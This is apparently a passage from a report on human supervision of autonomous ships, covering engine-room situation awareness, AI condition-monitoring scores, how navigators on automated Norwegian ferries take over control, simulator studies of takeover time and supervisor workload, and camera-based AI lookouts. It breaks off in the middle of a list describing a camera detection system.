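Machinery problems might be a greater risk on unmanned ships than on crewed ones. MUNIN calculated that unmanned ships could have about a tenth of the collision and foundering risk of crewed ships, mainly because computers do not tire, but engine breakdown and fire remained concerns. Crews spend much of their time on maintenance, and many systems need frequent attention to work reliably. Yet Han and colleagues found that later projects had built situation awareness aids for navigation but none for the engine room.

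To list what such an aid should contain, the researchers used goal-directed task analysis, in which they break a job into goals and ask experts what they need to know for each. Two second engineers gave 30 interviews, totaling about 50 hours, covering nine types of machine and twelve systems. For each machine type and system, the researchers asked what reflects its main function, what reflects its overall condition, and what could cause a change. They then added 39 practical questions, such as whether the engine's oil level is appropriate. Another 29 chief and second engineers reviewed the material in 28 hours of interviews.

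The result fills eleven pages. This is a small selection:

| | Level 1: readings | Level 2: what they mean | Level 3: what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main engine | speed, fuel setting, shaft torque; pressure and exhaust temperature of each cylinder | whether combustion is adequate; which cylinder departs from the average; how close values are to automatic slowdown or shutdown | future engine load |
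| Fuel | pressure, temperature and viscosity; pressure before and after filters; tank levels | whether delivery is adequate; whether a filter is clogging | future fuel demand; future tank levels |
| Cooling | sea temperature; pump pressures; temperatures before and after coolers; valve positions | whether cooling capacity meets demand; whether a filter or cooler is blocked | future sea temperature; marine organisms ahead; future heat to remove |
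| Lubrication | oil pressure, temperature, level, colour and water content | whether lubrication is adequate; whether rolling could disturb suction from the oil tank | no separate item; engineers judge from level and quality whether oil will need topping up |
| Electrical power | voltage, current, frequency, load, winding temperatures | how much capacity is spare; whether a manoeuvre calls for a second generator | future load, including thrusters, pumps and cranes |

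To decide whether the oil level is appropriate, an engineer needs to know the level, how far it is from the alarm point, how fast it is changing, and how rolling and pitching affect suction. *Viking Sky*'s engineers apparently missed the effect of rolling and pitching, which belongs to level 2.

Most of the items engineers need are readings, and they often use one reading for several judgements. They also compare readings with records from sea trials and earlier voyages. To decide what to do about a steam leak, they need 18 items, several from systems other than the boiler. Some of the information doesn't come from sensors, so copying the ship's existing displays ashore would not give engineers everything they need.

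The list covers only conventional diesel ships. It is based on what engineers say they use, so it may leave out patterns they recognise but cannot name. It also does not rank the items, which is a problem because a control centre that displayed all of them for six ships would overwhelm its operator.

### A slow loss of cooling

A hypothetical fault shows how the list is useful. Seawater enters the ship through a filter and cools fresh water in a heat exchanger. The fresh water cools the lubricating oil, the engine's intake air and the hotter water around the cylinders. A three-way valve keeps the fresh water at 36 °C by adjusting how much of it flows through the heat exchanger.

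Over several days, weed clogs the filter and the flow of seawater falls by a third. The heat carried away equals the flow times the specific heat of seawater times its rise in temperature, so if the engine gives off as much heat as before, the rise must grow from 8 degrees to 12. The cooler now works less well, and the valve keeps the fresh water at 36 °C by sending 65% of it through the cooler instead of 50%, and later 80%. This is another case of the camouflage Bainbridge described, because the control loop cancels the symptom until the valve can open no further. After that, a warmer sea or a higher engine speed will raise the temperatures of the water, oil and cylinders together.

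An engineer aboard has several chances to notice the filter clogging earlier. On a round of the engine room, they might read the gauges on either side of the filter, see the valve further over than last week, or hear a pump that is short of water. The bridge crew might also have mentioned seaweed. The remedy is to switch to another seawater inlet and clean the filter.

An operator with MUNIN's dashboard would see a green flag. The temperature has crossed no threshold, and the controller is correcting the problem successfully. (MUNIN's engine subsystem was meant to include some early detection of failures, which might have caught this one.) When the flag finally turns yellow, the operator asks the coordinator for an engineer, who begins with no history and several possible causes:

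- warmer sea: the seawater comes in warmer, and pressures are normal;
- heavier engine load: fuel setting and shaft torque are up;
- clogged filter: the pressure difference across the filter is up, and the pressure at the pump's inlet is down;
- worn pump: the pressure at its outlet is low, although its inlet is normal;
- blocked cooler: the pressure difference across the cooler is up;
- leaking fresh water: the level in the expansion tank is falling.

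Han and colleagues list all these readings. An engineer who has them and knows how the parts connect can find the cause from a desk. The centre could then slow the ship, and perhaps start another pump or change inlets, but nobody can clean the filter until a crew boards.

### Would fewer readings help?

*Advancing maritime technology* (2024) reports an experiment on how much of this to show. Sixteen marine engineers monitored a simulated engine room on two displays, both of which grouped readings by the judgement they help engineers make. One display showed every reading, while the other showed only those that engineers had rated most important and put the rest behind a click. Each of four runs lasted nine and a half minutes and contained two faults, one of them a worn cooling pump whose pressure fell from 2.1 to 1.5 bar. Every fault changed at least one reading visible without clicking.

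The displays worked equally well in the two easier runs. In the harder runs, which included the pump, engineers with the full display detected both faults faster and more often. Most participants clicked continually, and their attention stayed near the mouse cursor. The researchers had expected them to click occasionally, when something was unclear. Some participants in the harder runs correctly reported a reading's new value but did not realise that it had changed, which was an error in level 2 awareness rather than level 1.

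The experiment does not show that fewer readings are worse, since the clicking may have caused the worse results. It also covered only one ship, which the engineers had known for ten minutes, and only faults that developed within two minutes. Detecting a slower fault, such as a filter that clogs over days, would test attention differently.

### What AI condition monitoring adds

Condition-monitoring tools that learn from data go further than hiding some readings: they can replace many with a single score. One common method works as follows. From past voyages, a model learns what each reading should be at a given engine load and sea temperature. The tool subtracts this expected value from the measured one and divides by the usual scatter:

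z = (measured − expected) / standard deviation

It then combines the deviations, for instance as D = √(z₁² + z₂² + …), and converts D into a health score.

This would help in the cooling case. If the model predicts a valve position of 50%, with a usual scatter of 5 percentage points, a valve at 65% gives z = 3 while the temperature is still normal and the flag is still green. The operator might get days of warning. This comes close to meeting Man and colleagues' request for alarms that show a tendency.

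But different faults can give the same score. Suppose a clogged filter produces z = 3 for the valve and z = 4 for the pressure difference across the filter, with everything else normal. Then D = √(9 + 16) = 5. A blocked cooler might produce 3 for the valve and 4 for the pressure difference across the cooler, which also gives 5, as does a valve position sensor that is off by five standard deviations. An engineer would clean the filter in the first case, clean the cooler in the second, and replace the sensor in the third without changing anything on the engine. Operators need the separate readings to tell these faults apart. Sensor faults can be common. On one hybrid ferry that Man and Persson visited, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of failed battery sensors.

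The obvious remedy is to show the largest deviations beside the score, and the display experiment suggests they should be visible without a click. *Future Directions for Human-Centered Transparent Systems for Engine Room Monitoring* (2021) likewise proposes transparent systems as one way to deal with the complexity of the engine room and the inability of operators ashore to sense it directly.

With a learned score, the engineer's mental model also has to include which readings feed the score and which voyages it was learned from. A ship that has only sailed in cold water may get a poor score in the tropics even when nothing is wrong. If the tool keeps retraining on recent data, it may come to treat a slowly clogging filter as normal. Knowing how cooling works does not help the engineer foresee either error.

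MacKinnon, Man and colleagues (2015), in *Command and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, warned that when a complex system with opaque "artificial intelligence" fails suddenly, a stressed operator may be unable to find the fault in time. The MUNIN trials did not test this argument. Neither Man and Persson's fieldwork nor the display experiment compared engineers with and without a learned score. A useful test would give engineers the same slow faults with the score alone, the readings alone, or both, and ask them when they noticed each fault and what caused it.

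## Automated ferries in Norway: what navigators learn from daily use

Navigators on some Norwegian car ferries have worked with automated steering long enough to form habits, whereas the mariners in MUNIN's trials had an hour of practice with the system they were testing. For *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) interviewed five of these navigators on two ferries, which they call *Korsvika* and *Vikhammer*, and watched the work on *Korsvika*'s bridge. They had earlier interviewed nine designers and researchers working on control centres for automated ships. *From captain to button-presser* (Veitch, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) also relies on five ferry operators, probably the same people, so the two papers are best read as one study.

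A second team, Aalberg, Wahl and Lamvik (2023), covered more ships. For *Adopt or adapt?*, they spent nine days on six ferries with similar equipment and interviewed 33 crew members, 19 of them bridge officers. Both teams kept their ferries anonymous, so it is unclear whether they met some of the same crews.

### What the ferry does by itself

*Korsvika* is 140 metres long and carries up to 200 cars on a crossing of less than 45 minutes. Its auto-crossing function follows a fixed route to a timetable, adjusting course and speed, and its auto-docking function brings the ferry in to the quay. *Vikhammer* has only auto-crossing.

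Once *Korsvika* is clear of the dock, the navigator presses a button marked AUTO CROSS, and the thruster handles begin to move by themselves. The navigator sits back and looks out of the window, glancing now and then at the radar and the electronic chart. A second crew member keeps a lookout too, because auto-crossing cannot avoid other vessels. When the ferry has to give way, the navigator presses MANUAL, reduces thrust, lets the other ship pass ahead and presses AUTO CROSS again.

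Near the dock, a loud beep and a recorded voice announce that docking is about to start, and the navigator presses AUTO DOCK. On ferries without auto-docking, the alarm signals the navigator to take manual control. If nobody responds to several alarms, the ferry stops some distance from the dock and holds its position. The system therefore hands back control at one predictable point on each trip, and navigators have to notice for themselves any other reason to intervene.

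Some of *Korsvika*'s navigators call the system Betty, after its female voice. When the ship is docking automatically, a captain tells the mate that "Betty's taking care of it", and the mate confirms. Both officers then know the ship's mode, which *Manawanui*'s officers lost track of.

### When navigators take over

The two teams heard of these habits, though not every crew had all of them:

| Situation | What navigators do | What they have learned |
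|---|---|---|
| Small boat or sailboat near the route | press MANUAL, then slow down or turn | the ferry will not avoid the boat, and people in small boats often misjudge the ferry's speed |
| Strong wind | steer by hand, zigzagging across the waves | auto-crossing keeps to its line even if the ferry rolls |
| Ambulance call | steer by hand | auto-crossing saves energy rather than time |
| Fog | leave the docking to the system, or let the ferry stop off the quay while they look around | the ferry can dock or hold its position when nobody can see the quay |
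| Queue at the quay | ignore the alarms until the ferry stops | the emergency stop is also a convenient way to wait |
| Ordinary approach without auto-docking | take over at the third or fourth alarm | after an earlier takeover, the ferry can drop into the wrong mode |

The rule about wind shows that navigators consider more than safety at sea. A navigator whom the researchers call Robin says auto-crossing works in a strong wind, but passengers can fall and hurt themselves when the ferry rolls. Robin therefore sails "a little North and then a little South", even though nothing has failed and no alarm has sounded.

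The last two habits in the table break a written rule. In *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, Aalberg quotes a procedure that requires the navigator to take over at any alarm from auto-crossing. One captain said he waits because, if he takes over at the first alarm, he has to remember to accelerate a little or the ferry changes from transit to manoeuvring mode. If he waits, it glides into the dock. Aalberg and colleagues think waiting probably reduces the safety margin, since the ferry arrives faster. They view the deliberate stop in fog more favourably, since it lets the officers give their full attention to their surroundings.

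*Does it do the same as we would?* (Aalberg, Holen et al., 2024) describes navigators who moved from scepticism to trust, and sometimes to overreliance, as they compared the ferry's handling with their own idea of good seamanship. Their trust appears to be fairly specific, as Lee and See recommended. They admire the system's docking in fog, but take over when they see a sailboat. However, they rely on the system most in fog, when they are least able to judge its docking because they cannot check it by eye.

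Aalberg reports a survey consistent with the idea that trust comes from use. Some 2,000 bridge officers rated their trust in the automation already on their ships at an average of 4.08 out of 5. Nearly 7,000 seafarers rated whether more autonomy would make seafaring safer, and their average was 2.19. The groups and the questions differed, so the gap is only suggestive.

### Keeping the feel of the ship

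*Korsvika*'s navigators use the automation on 50–70% of crossings. They steer by hand at least twice a shift "so as not to forget how that works", as one of them, Henrik, put it. After a holiday, they may steer by hand for a whole shift. The company has since written manual practice into its procedures. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Does not fear for his job after first automatic fjord crossing* reports that the ferry company Bastø Fosen requires at least two manual dockings per watch, which may be the same rule.

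On *Vikhammer*, the crew use auto-crossing on nearly every trip. One navigator, Magnus, had not steered manually for a year and a half, except perhaps on an occasional ambulance call. If he does steer manually on those calls, he practises only when he is in a hurry, which is close to the situation Bainbridge described. Veitch and colleagues also report boredom, stretched resources and friction within the organisation.

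Veitch and colleagues infer from Henrik's remarks that skill may fade within days. That is possible, but they did not measure ship handling. The comparison between the ferries is also weak, because it rests on three officers from one ferry and two from the other, and the ferries have different owners and equipment.

Interviews with five navigators are enough to show that a habit exists and that it can surprise a designer, but not how common it is. The interviews also do not establish that the navigators' mental models are correct, because the researchers did not test whether the navigators could predict what the ferry would do in a given situation.

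### How designers see the same work

The nine designers and researchers pictured a control centre with large screens and plenty of data. Four of them brought up situation awareness, and one went through the three levels as a list of design needs. Four described the operator as having to be "in the loop". The hard part, one said, was to get the operator there in the shortest possible time. Another, Tommy, wanted to measure response times, so that a company could document that a warning of, say, ten seconds was enough. "Today, nobody knows," he said. (Later simulator experiments have tried to find out.)

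The navigators called themselves the backup. They attributed their decisions to experience and rules of thumb, and did not mention situation awareness. Veitch and colleagues conclude that designers discount the skill and judgement that go into taking over from the automation.

Part of this contrast arises because the designers were describing a future control centre, while the navigators were describing the ferry they had sailed that week. The paper also doesn't say that any of these designers had built the ferries' systems. The navigators' silence about situation awareness doesn't mean much either, because Robin shows level 3 awareness without using the term when imagining passengers falling over.

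But the two groups disagree about how control changes hands. Tommy's ten-second figure applies to a handover, in which the system detects a problem and passes control to a person. Most of the interventions that navigators describe are takeovers, in which the person notices something and takes control. The sailboat, the rolling and the ambulance do not trigger a warning, so the ten seconds have no starting point. A display that explains why the automation has stopped would not help with any of them. Designers who think mainly of handovers could therefore meet their target for response time and still leave the supervisor poorly equipped for most of the job.

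### Why use teaches what a manual does not

If a crossing and turnaround together take 45 minutes, a ferry makes 14 trips in *Korsvika*'s ten-and-a-half-hour working day. On each trip the navigator expects the ferry to behave a certain way and finds out within minutes whether it does. The ship, route and quay stay the same, so if the navigator does one thing differently and the ferry behaves differently, the cause is usually plain.

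The captain who waits for the third or fourth alarm learned about the change of mode in this way. The crews who use the emergency stop for waiting effectively ran an experiment by choosing a calm evening, ignoring the alarms and watching what happened. A manual writer can explain that the ferry stops if nobody responds, but would have to think of the queue at the quay to suggest stopping on purpose.

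Navigators also learn from each other. They phone colleagues on sister ships to compare methods, or just because they are bored. Aalberg and colleagues heard the story of the deliberate stop from several shifts. Formal courses mattered less, as only one of the three routes required one and few of the officers there considered it important. A newcomer typically spends 20 to 30 hours aboard with an experienced navigator, without a checklist. The crew of one ferry decided for themselves that newcomers must master the autopilot, auto-crossing and manual sailing. One captain complained that the company paid too little attention to "system understanding", and said that officers who had taken part in testing with the supplier had learned more than the rest.

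As that complaint suggests, the main weakness of learning by use is that it covers only what has happened so far. *Royal Majesty*'s officers had also learned from experience, but only about short, noisy GPS failures. The ferry crews know that their ship holds its position after an emergency stop, but they may not know what that depends on. If the ferry uses satellite positioning to stay in place and the reported position drifts, the ferry will drift with it, and in fog the officers might not see the quay getting closer. Aalberg and colleagues similarly worry that a captain who uses a function in an unintended way cannot foresee all its effects on connected systems.

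Taking over also gives navigators less evidence of how well the automation works. A navigator who steers by hand whenever it is windy doesn't find out whether auto-crossing handles wind better since the last software update.

What navigators learn on one ferry may be wrong on another. Aalberg notes that the auto-crossing he studied gives no collision warning. Kongsberg Maritime's *Automatic ferry enters regular service following world-first crossing with passengers onboard*, from 2020, describes a ferry that sounds an alarm if another vessel is on a collision course. An officer used to this alarm might wait for one on a ferry that has similar buttons but no collision warning.

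### How much of this is AI?

Both papers by Veitch and colleagues discuss collaboration with AI, but they offer little evidence about AI-enabled subsystems. On *Korsvika*, machine learning was planned but not yet in use. Cameras in the bow recorded passing traffic, and developers could use the recordings to train software to classify vessels. The functions the navigators were using did not yet have cameras to detect vessels.

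The papers do not name the equipment, but Kongsberg Maritime's *Ferry operations at the push of a button* describes functions with the same names on Bastø Fosen's ferries. Auto-docking uses the control algorithms of dynamic positioning, an established technique for holding a ship in place with its thrusters. Auto-crossing uses data from earlier trips to create an efficient route. Developers recorded navigators' actions over many months and needed data from thousands of crossings, including manual ones. The crews liked the automatic mode so much that the engineers ran short of manual trips. It is unclear from this account whether a learned model steers the ferry or engineers used the recordings to choose and tune a route.

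Navigators can learn how an automated ferry behaves by using it, in large part because it does the same thing every time. In trials, one of these ferries consistently arrived within two seconds of schedule, according to Kongsberg Maritime. Software that recognises boats in camera images is less regular. It may respond differently to two boats that look alike to a navigator, so past crossings become a poorer guide to what the ferry will do.

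Some ferries already do more than follow a fixed route. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* (2024) describes one whose system prompts the navigator to approve route changes. The navigator has to judge each proposed change and also notice when the ferry is about to do something unsuitable.

### Could a supervisor ashore learn the same things?

Veitch and colleagues chose the ferries as a stand-in for control centres because no full-scale centre for highly automated ships existed at the time. *Challenges and opportunities in remote operations of automated passenger ferries* examines a more recent plan to replace the operator aboard MF *Estelle*, a small autonomous ferry in Stockholm, with a centre that oversees several vessels. In March 2026, *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News) reported that the first autonomous ferries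 on Norwegian routes were due that autumn.

A supervisor ashore who watches three ferries would have the advantage of seeing three times as many crossings as a navigator on one of them, and so should meet unusual conditions sooner. Navigators could easily include the shore centre in their telephone calls between sister ships.

Other knowledge would be harder to acquire. A supervisor can read the angle of roll on a screen, but Robin's rule comes from feeling the deck move and seeing how passengers cope. Local customs would be hard to learn too. Some captains told Aalberg that on their route a large cruise ship expects the ferry to wait, even when the COLREGs give the ferry the right to keep its course, and that insisting on the rule could be dangerous. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, asks how automation will learn about local peculiarities such as a seabed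 that raises awkward waves in certain weather. A former ferry captain would bring such knowledge ashore, at least for the old route, but a supervisor who had never sailed there would have to get it from colleagues.

The greatest obstacle is probably that supervisors ashore would take over less often. Ferry navigators can press MANUAL whenever they like, losing a minute or two, and they learn from the result. A supervisor with other ships to watch has a reason not to take over. Ocean Autonomy's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* raises the possibility that companies might penalise operators for taking control. Such a penalty could delay a necessary intervention and would also discourage the small, unnecessary ones from which the ferry navigators learned how their system behaves.

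## Taking over from an autonomous ship: the simulator experiments

Tommy, an interviewee in the ferry study, wanted evidence that a warning of, say, ten seconds gives a supervisor enough time to take control. Some of the same researchers, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, later ran a related experiment, reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024). They gave people either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, and also varied four other conditions.

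The 32 participants were experienced navigators or video game players. They supervised simulated ferries from NTNU's Shore Control Lab, which the doctoral thesis *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023) describes as a full-scale prototype of a remote control centre. Each participant went through a handover and then a takeover, which they had to detect themselves. Veitch (2023) published the raw data on performance and reaction time as a dataset for the paper.

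Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) had described the results somewhat differently in a preprint with the same title:

| Condition | Settings | 2024 paper | 2023 preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | gamers or navigators | neither group excelled | an effect in combination with number of vessels and decision support, favouring gamers |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | more effect on boredom than on performance | an effect in combination with time available |
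| Vessels | one or three | worse with three | a direct effect |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | worse with 20 | a direct effect |
| Decision support system | present or absent | worse without it | a direct effect |

Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants, so each person probably had a different one. If so, each row of the table compares 16 people with 16 others, and the combined effect of two conditions is estimated from groups of eight. The small groups may be why the combined effects in the preprint are missing from the later summary. The direct effects of vessels, time and decision support appear in both versions and are safer to rely on.

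People did worse with 20 seconds than with 60, which makes Tommy's ten seconds look too short. But comparing only two times cannot show how much time is enough. The experiment also cannot show whether takeovers are harder than handovers, because the takeover always came second. Participants had by then practised one intervention and had reason to expect another, unlike a supervisor on an ordinary watch, who may have seen nothing go wrong for weeks.

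The small effect of monitoring time also offers limited reassurance about real watches, which last for hours. The longer monitoring period was thirty minutes, roughly how long people kept up effective visual attention in the laboratory work that Bainbridge cited, so it ended at about the point where attention should start to decline.

### Why navigators did no better than gamers

One possible reason is that the experiment was small. With 16 people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or more, meaning that the average navigator does better than at least 84% of the gamers. They could easily have missed a smaller but still useful advantage for navigators.

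It's also possible that the groups had different strengths that cancelled out. Veitch and colleagues found that both had skills they could transfer to the task. Navigators know how ships handle and what other vessels are likely to do. Gamers presumably have more practice at finding information on a screen and reacting quickly. Neither group had much time to learn how these particular ferries behaved, whereas *Korsvika*'s navigators had many crossings to learn how their ship behaved. A mental model of ships in general may be of limited use in the first 20 seconds if the supervisor has no mental model of the particular ship's automation.

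These results suggest that a navigator's certificate is not enough to qualify someone as a supervisor. They don't justify hiring gamers in place of navigators, because an event that lasts a minute or less gives navigators little chance to use their knowledge of local customs, machinery or passenger comfort. A more informative experiment would have both groups supervise the same ferries for some weeks, then give them a fault that neither had seen.

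### The steps of a takeover

A single reaction time covers several pieces of work, and a poor mental model can slow down any of them:

| Step | What the supervisor needs to know beforehand | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | how the ship normally behaves at this point of the trip | they wait for an alarm that may not come |
| Identify the ship and the subsystem | which symptoms belong to which subsystem | they check a healthy subsystem first |
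| Establish who or what is in control | the modes, and which commands each mode ignores | they give commands that have no effect |
| Find the cause | what the subsystem depends on | they try remedies one after another |
| Choose an action | what the ship can still do with this fault | they choose a manoeuvre that needs the failed part |
| Act | how control passes, and how quickly the ship responds | they correct too much, or too late |

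In a handover, the alarm completes the first step and normally identifies the ship, whereas in a takeover the supervisor has to do everything. Most of the interventions the ferry navigators described were takeovers.

Nobody can work carefully through six steps in 20 seconds, so a sensible supervisor would first do something that is safe whatever the cause, such as stopping a ferry in open water, and diagnose the fault later. But skipping the question of who or what is in control is dangerous. *Manawanui*'s officers ordered full astern, which would have been a reasonable response to almost any fault, and the ship sped up because the autopilot was on.

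It can be unclear even to investigators who or what had control. In August 2025, Jeans reported for Reuters on two accidents during US Navy tests of autonomous boats. In a July test off California, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Some weeks earlier, another autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water; rescuers recovered the captain.

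An anonymous source with direct knowledge of the accidents blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The report does not establish whether a person, the onboard system or the external software commanded the towed boat to accelerate, or which of them controlled the boat that hit the other. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

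### How much time ships allow

A person taking over a merchant ship at sea usually has minutes to do so. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They reasoned that, to a captain in the cabin, a crewed ship is much like an autonomous one, since it sails without the captain's involvement until it needs help.

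| | Time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

On average, this left about seven minutes to decide and act in the recent cases and five in the stressful ones. But nine captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the slowest needed ten. A container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

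These times are estimates from memory, and a survey of captains will miss some of the calls that came too late. They also include the walk to the bridge, which a supervisor at a desk does not have to make. But a captain aboard has been feeling the ship move and probably knows the weather and the traffic, which a supervisor who has been busy with another ship may have to find out.

In the 37 most stressful cases, the captains rated the junior officer's handover effective 27 times, and the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment only 18 times. Wróbel and colleagues point out that a person can pass on information that doesn't fit a standard format. This is an advantage, but the captains were rating how helpful the briefing was, not whether it was correct. *Manawanui*'s captain also got a clear briefing from the officer of the watch, but the diagnosis in it was wrong.

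Porathe proposes a better alarm for supervisors ashore, a display that opens automatically when the ship signals that it needs help. It would show the situation, the ship's interpretation of it and its planned action, with a timer counting down to when the ship will act unless the supervisor decides otherwise. The ship may already be carrying out its plan. Porathe intends the display for decisions one to ten minutes ahead and thinks the ship must handle anything that needs a split-second response entirely on its own. By that standard, designers should not build a ferry that gives its supervisor only 20 seconds to respond.

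The display would help mainly with handovers. As Porathe acknowledges, it will not open if the ship hasn't detected the problem, and if the ship has misdiagnosed it, the supervisor will lose time on irrelevant information.

### What people stop noticing when the autopilot steers

In a takeover, the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided, and there is some evidence that automation makes this harder. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (2023), Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues asked 16 students in Berlin, none with a boating licence, to take a simulated 75-metre coaster through a Danish fjord. Each student steered one route by hand and let an autopilot steer the other. Half also had a heavy load of side tasks, such as remembering a four-digit number for a minute.

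The researchers gave students a SAGAT test three times on each route, with two questions for each level of situation awareness. Students scored lower with the autopilot than when steering by hand (p = 0.0008), and the group with more side tasks scored lower than the other group (p = 0.019). The two effects added up, so the autopilot did not offset the extra side tasks by giving students less to do.

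The autopilot had its clearest effect on level 3 (projection) and no significant effect on the other two levels. Müller-Plath and colleagues take this as a sign that accident reports, which mostly identify failures of perception, leave out failures of projection. They may be right, but the level 3 questions asked for the distance to the next waypoint and the change of course there, which students needed to know only when steering by hand. Those on autopilot may have sensibly ignored information they didn't need, rather than lost their ability to foresee danger.

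More worryingly, at level 1, students were worse at saying how many other vessels were close by when the autopilot was on, although the display marked those vessels in bright red. They were slightly better at describing buildings on the shore, so they evidently kept looking around, but at things that mattered less to the ship. It is uncertain whether professional navigators would do the same, since they have been taught where to look.

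### Coming back after an interruption

A supervisor with several ships often has to return to one after attending to another. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) tested a simple aid for this. Twenty-two students monitored a simulated dynamic positioning system, whose display showed nine fluctuating values, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. When an alarm sounded, the student had to use a set of rules to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach".

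In half of the scenarios, the students spent the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task. Half of the scenarios showed an arrow beside any value that had recently risen or fallen by more than a set amount, and the arrow stayed there once it appeared.

| | Correct responses | Time to a correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Watching throughout, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 seconds |
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 seconds |
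| Interrupted, with arrows | 78% | 23.9 seconds |

The arrows restored almost all the accuracy lost to the interruption, but recovered only 2.5 of the nearly 12 seconds lost. Van der Kleij and colleagues explain this by dividing recovery into two parts. People have to remember what they were doing, and then find out what has changed. The arrows help only with the second part. They didn't help students who had been watching throughout, whose accuracy was 70% with arrows and 80% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

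The aid is promising because it is simple, and a control centre could add it to the readings of any subsystem, whether or not that subsystem uses machine learning. It has two limitations for ships. The arrows responded only to changes that happened within five seconds, so a slow fault such as a clogging filter would not have triggered one. The students also did not need to understand the system, because they were given rules that matched each combination of values to a response. A supervisor who sees three arrows still has to know what could make those three values change together.

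### How many ships can one person supervise?

MUNIN's figure was six ships per operator. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) describes the routine behind this figure, in which the operator watches each ship closely for five minutes and then all six passively for half an hour. If operators repeat this every hour, each ship goes 55 minutes between close looks.

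At MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, Arholm tested a control centre modelled partly on MUNIN's. Thirteen men with some experience of navigation supervised one, three or six ships in four half-hour sessions. Three of the four sessions contained an incident, such as a rudder failure or another vessel breaking the COLREGs. The system made no sounds and opened no warning windows, because Arholm did not want participants to rely on alarms.

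| Ships | Self-rated awareness (lower is better) | Self-rated workload (lower is better) | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 2.55 | 2.58 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 52 seconds |

Participants with more ships felt less aware and felt that their workload was heavier, with most of the change coming between one ship and three. The differences in reaction time and passing distance were not statistically significant, but with only four or five people in each group, the experiment could have missed real differences. In one incident, people with one ship passed at an average distance of about 200 metres and the others at under 60 metres, but in another incident the people with three ships kept furthest away.

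Participants who felt more aware also thought they had performed better, but they did not keep significantly further from the other vessel. Their self-ratings are therefore a poor basis for setting a limit. Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse with three ferries than with one, which is better evidence, although it doesn't establish that three is too many.

A fixed number of ships per supervisor may be the wrong thing to look for, because the danger comes when two ships need help at once. Suppose each ship needs ten minutes of help once in a 12-hour watch, at a random time. With n ships, the expected number of calls that arrive during another call is about n × (n − 1) × 10/720. For three ships, that is 0.08 per watch, or one overlap every 12 watches. For six ships, it is five times as high, at 0.42 per watch, or one overlap every two or three watches. The figure would be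 higher for ships in the same area, since a storm or a failure of the communications link would affect several at once.

### A copy of the ship's decision system ashore

When the link fails, the supervisor loses the camera and radar pictures and the ship's position on the chart. Porathe thinks the ship should then do whatever carries the least risk. It might carry on if it is in mid-ocean with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, or leave the traffic lane and stop if it is in the English Channel. A supervisor who wants to warn other ships or send help needs to know what the ship is doing.

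Porathe proposes running an exact copy of the ship's decision system in the control centre. While the link works, the copy receives the same data as the original and should reach the same decisions. When the link fails, the copy continues from the last known situation and shows the supervisor what the ship is probably doing. It might also pick up AIS broadcasts through other vessels and coastal stations. Porathe presents this as an untested concept and expects the simulation to be useful only briefly before it goes out of date.

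The idea is especially attractive for AI-enabled subsystems because engineers can copy a learned model exactly without understanding its reasoning. A supervisor could then see what the ship would do, even if nobody could explain why.

However, the copy ashore matches the ship's system only while both have the same data. Suppose a ship is sailing at 12 knots when the link fails. A minute later, its radar detects a fishing boat without AIS, and it turns 30 degrees to starboard. The copy has no data on the boat, so it shows the ship continuing straight ahead. Five minutes after the turn, the ship has sailed one nautical mile on its new course and is about half a nautical mile from the position on the supervisor's screen. Extra data ashore can cause the same problem. If the copy receives an AIS broadcast that the ship has missed, it may show the ship avoiding a vessel that the ship has not detected.

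The estimated position that misled *Royal Majesty*'s officers looked like a real one. A control centre with a parallel copy would need to make the simulated picture look plainly different from the live one and show how old the last real data are. Supervisors would also need to understand that the copy is not an independent check, because if the gyrocompass were faulty, both systems would receive the wrong heading and make the same mistake.

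Supervisors could also practise with a copy, though Porathe does not discuss this. While the ships are sailing normally, supervisors could give the copy an altered situation, such as a heading that is three degrees wrong, predict what the ship would do and compare their prediction with the copy's response. Supervisors ashore will have fewer chances than ferry navigators to learn by taking over, and this practice would let them find gaps in their mental models without putting a ship at risk.

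## Camera lookouts: what a learned perception system changes

When researchers visited the ferry *Korsvika*, its software for recognising boats in camera images was still only planned. Shipowners can now buy such software. The *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, from Germany's Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency (BSH), covers 26 camera systems that the agency evaluated in 2023, 15 of which had AI-based object detection. BSH knew of no independent comparison between the products and relied mostly on the makers' own descriptions, which it warned might be biased.

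### From the image to the label

One of these products is the Sentry, made by SEA.AI, which the agency tried out in the German Bight. The company's *Frequently asked questions* explains how the system gets from an image to an alarm:

1. Thermal and colour cameras film the sea, at up to 16 frames a second.
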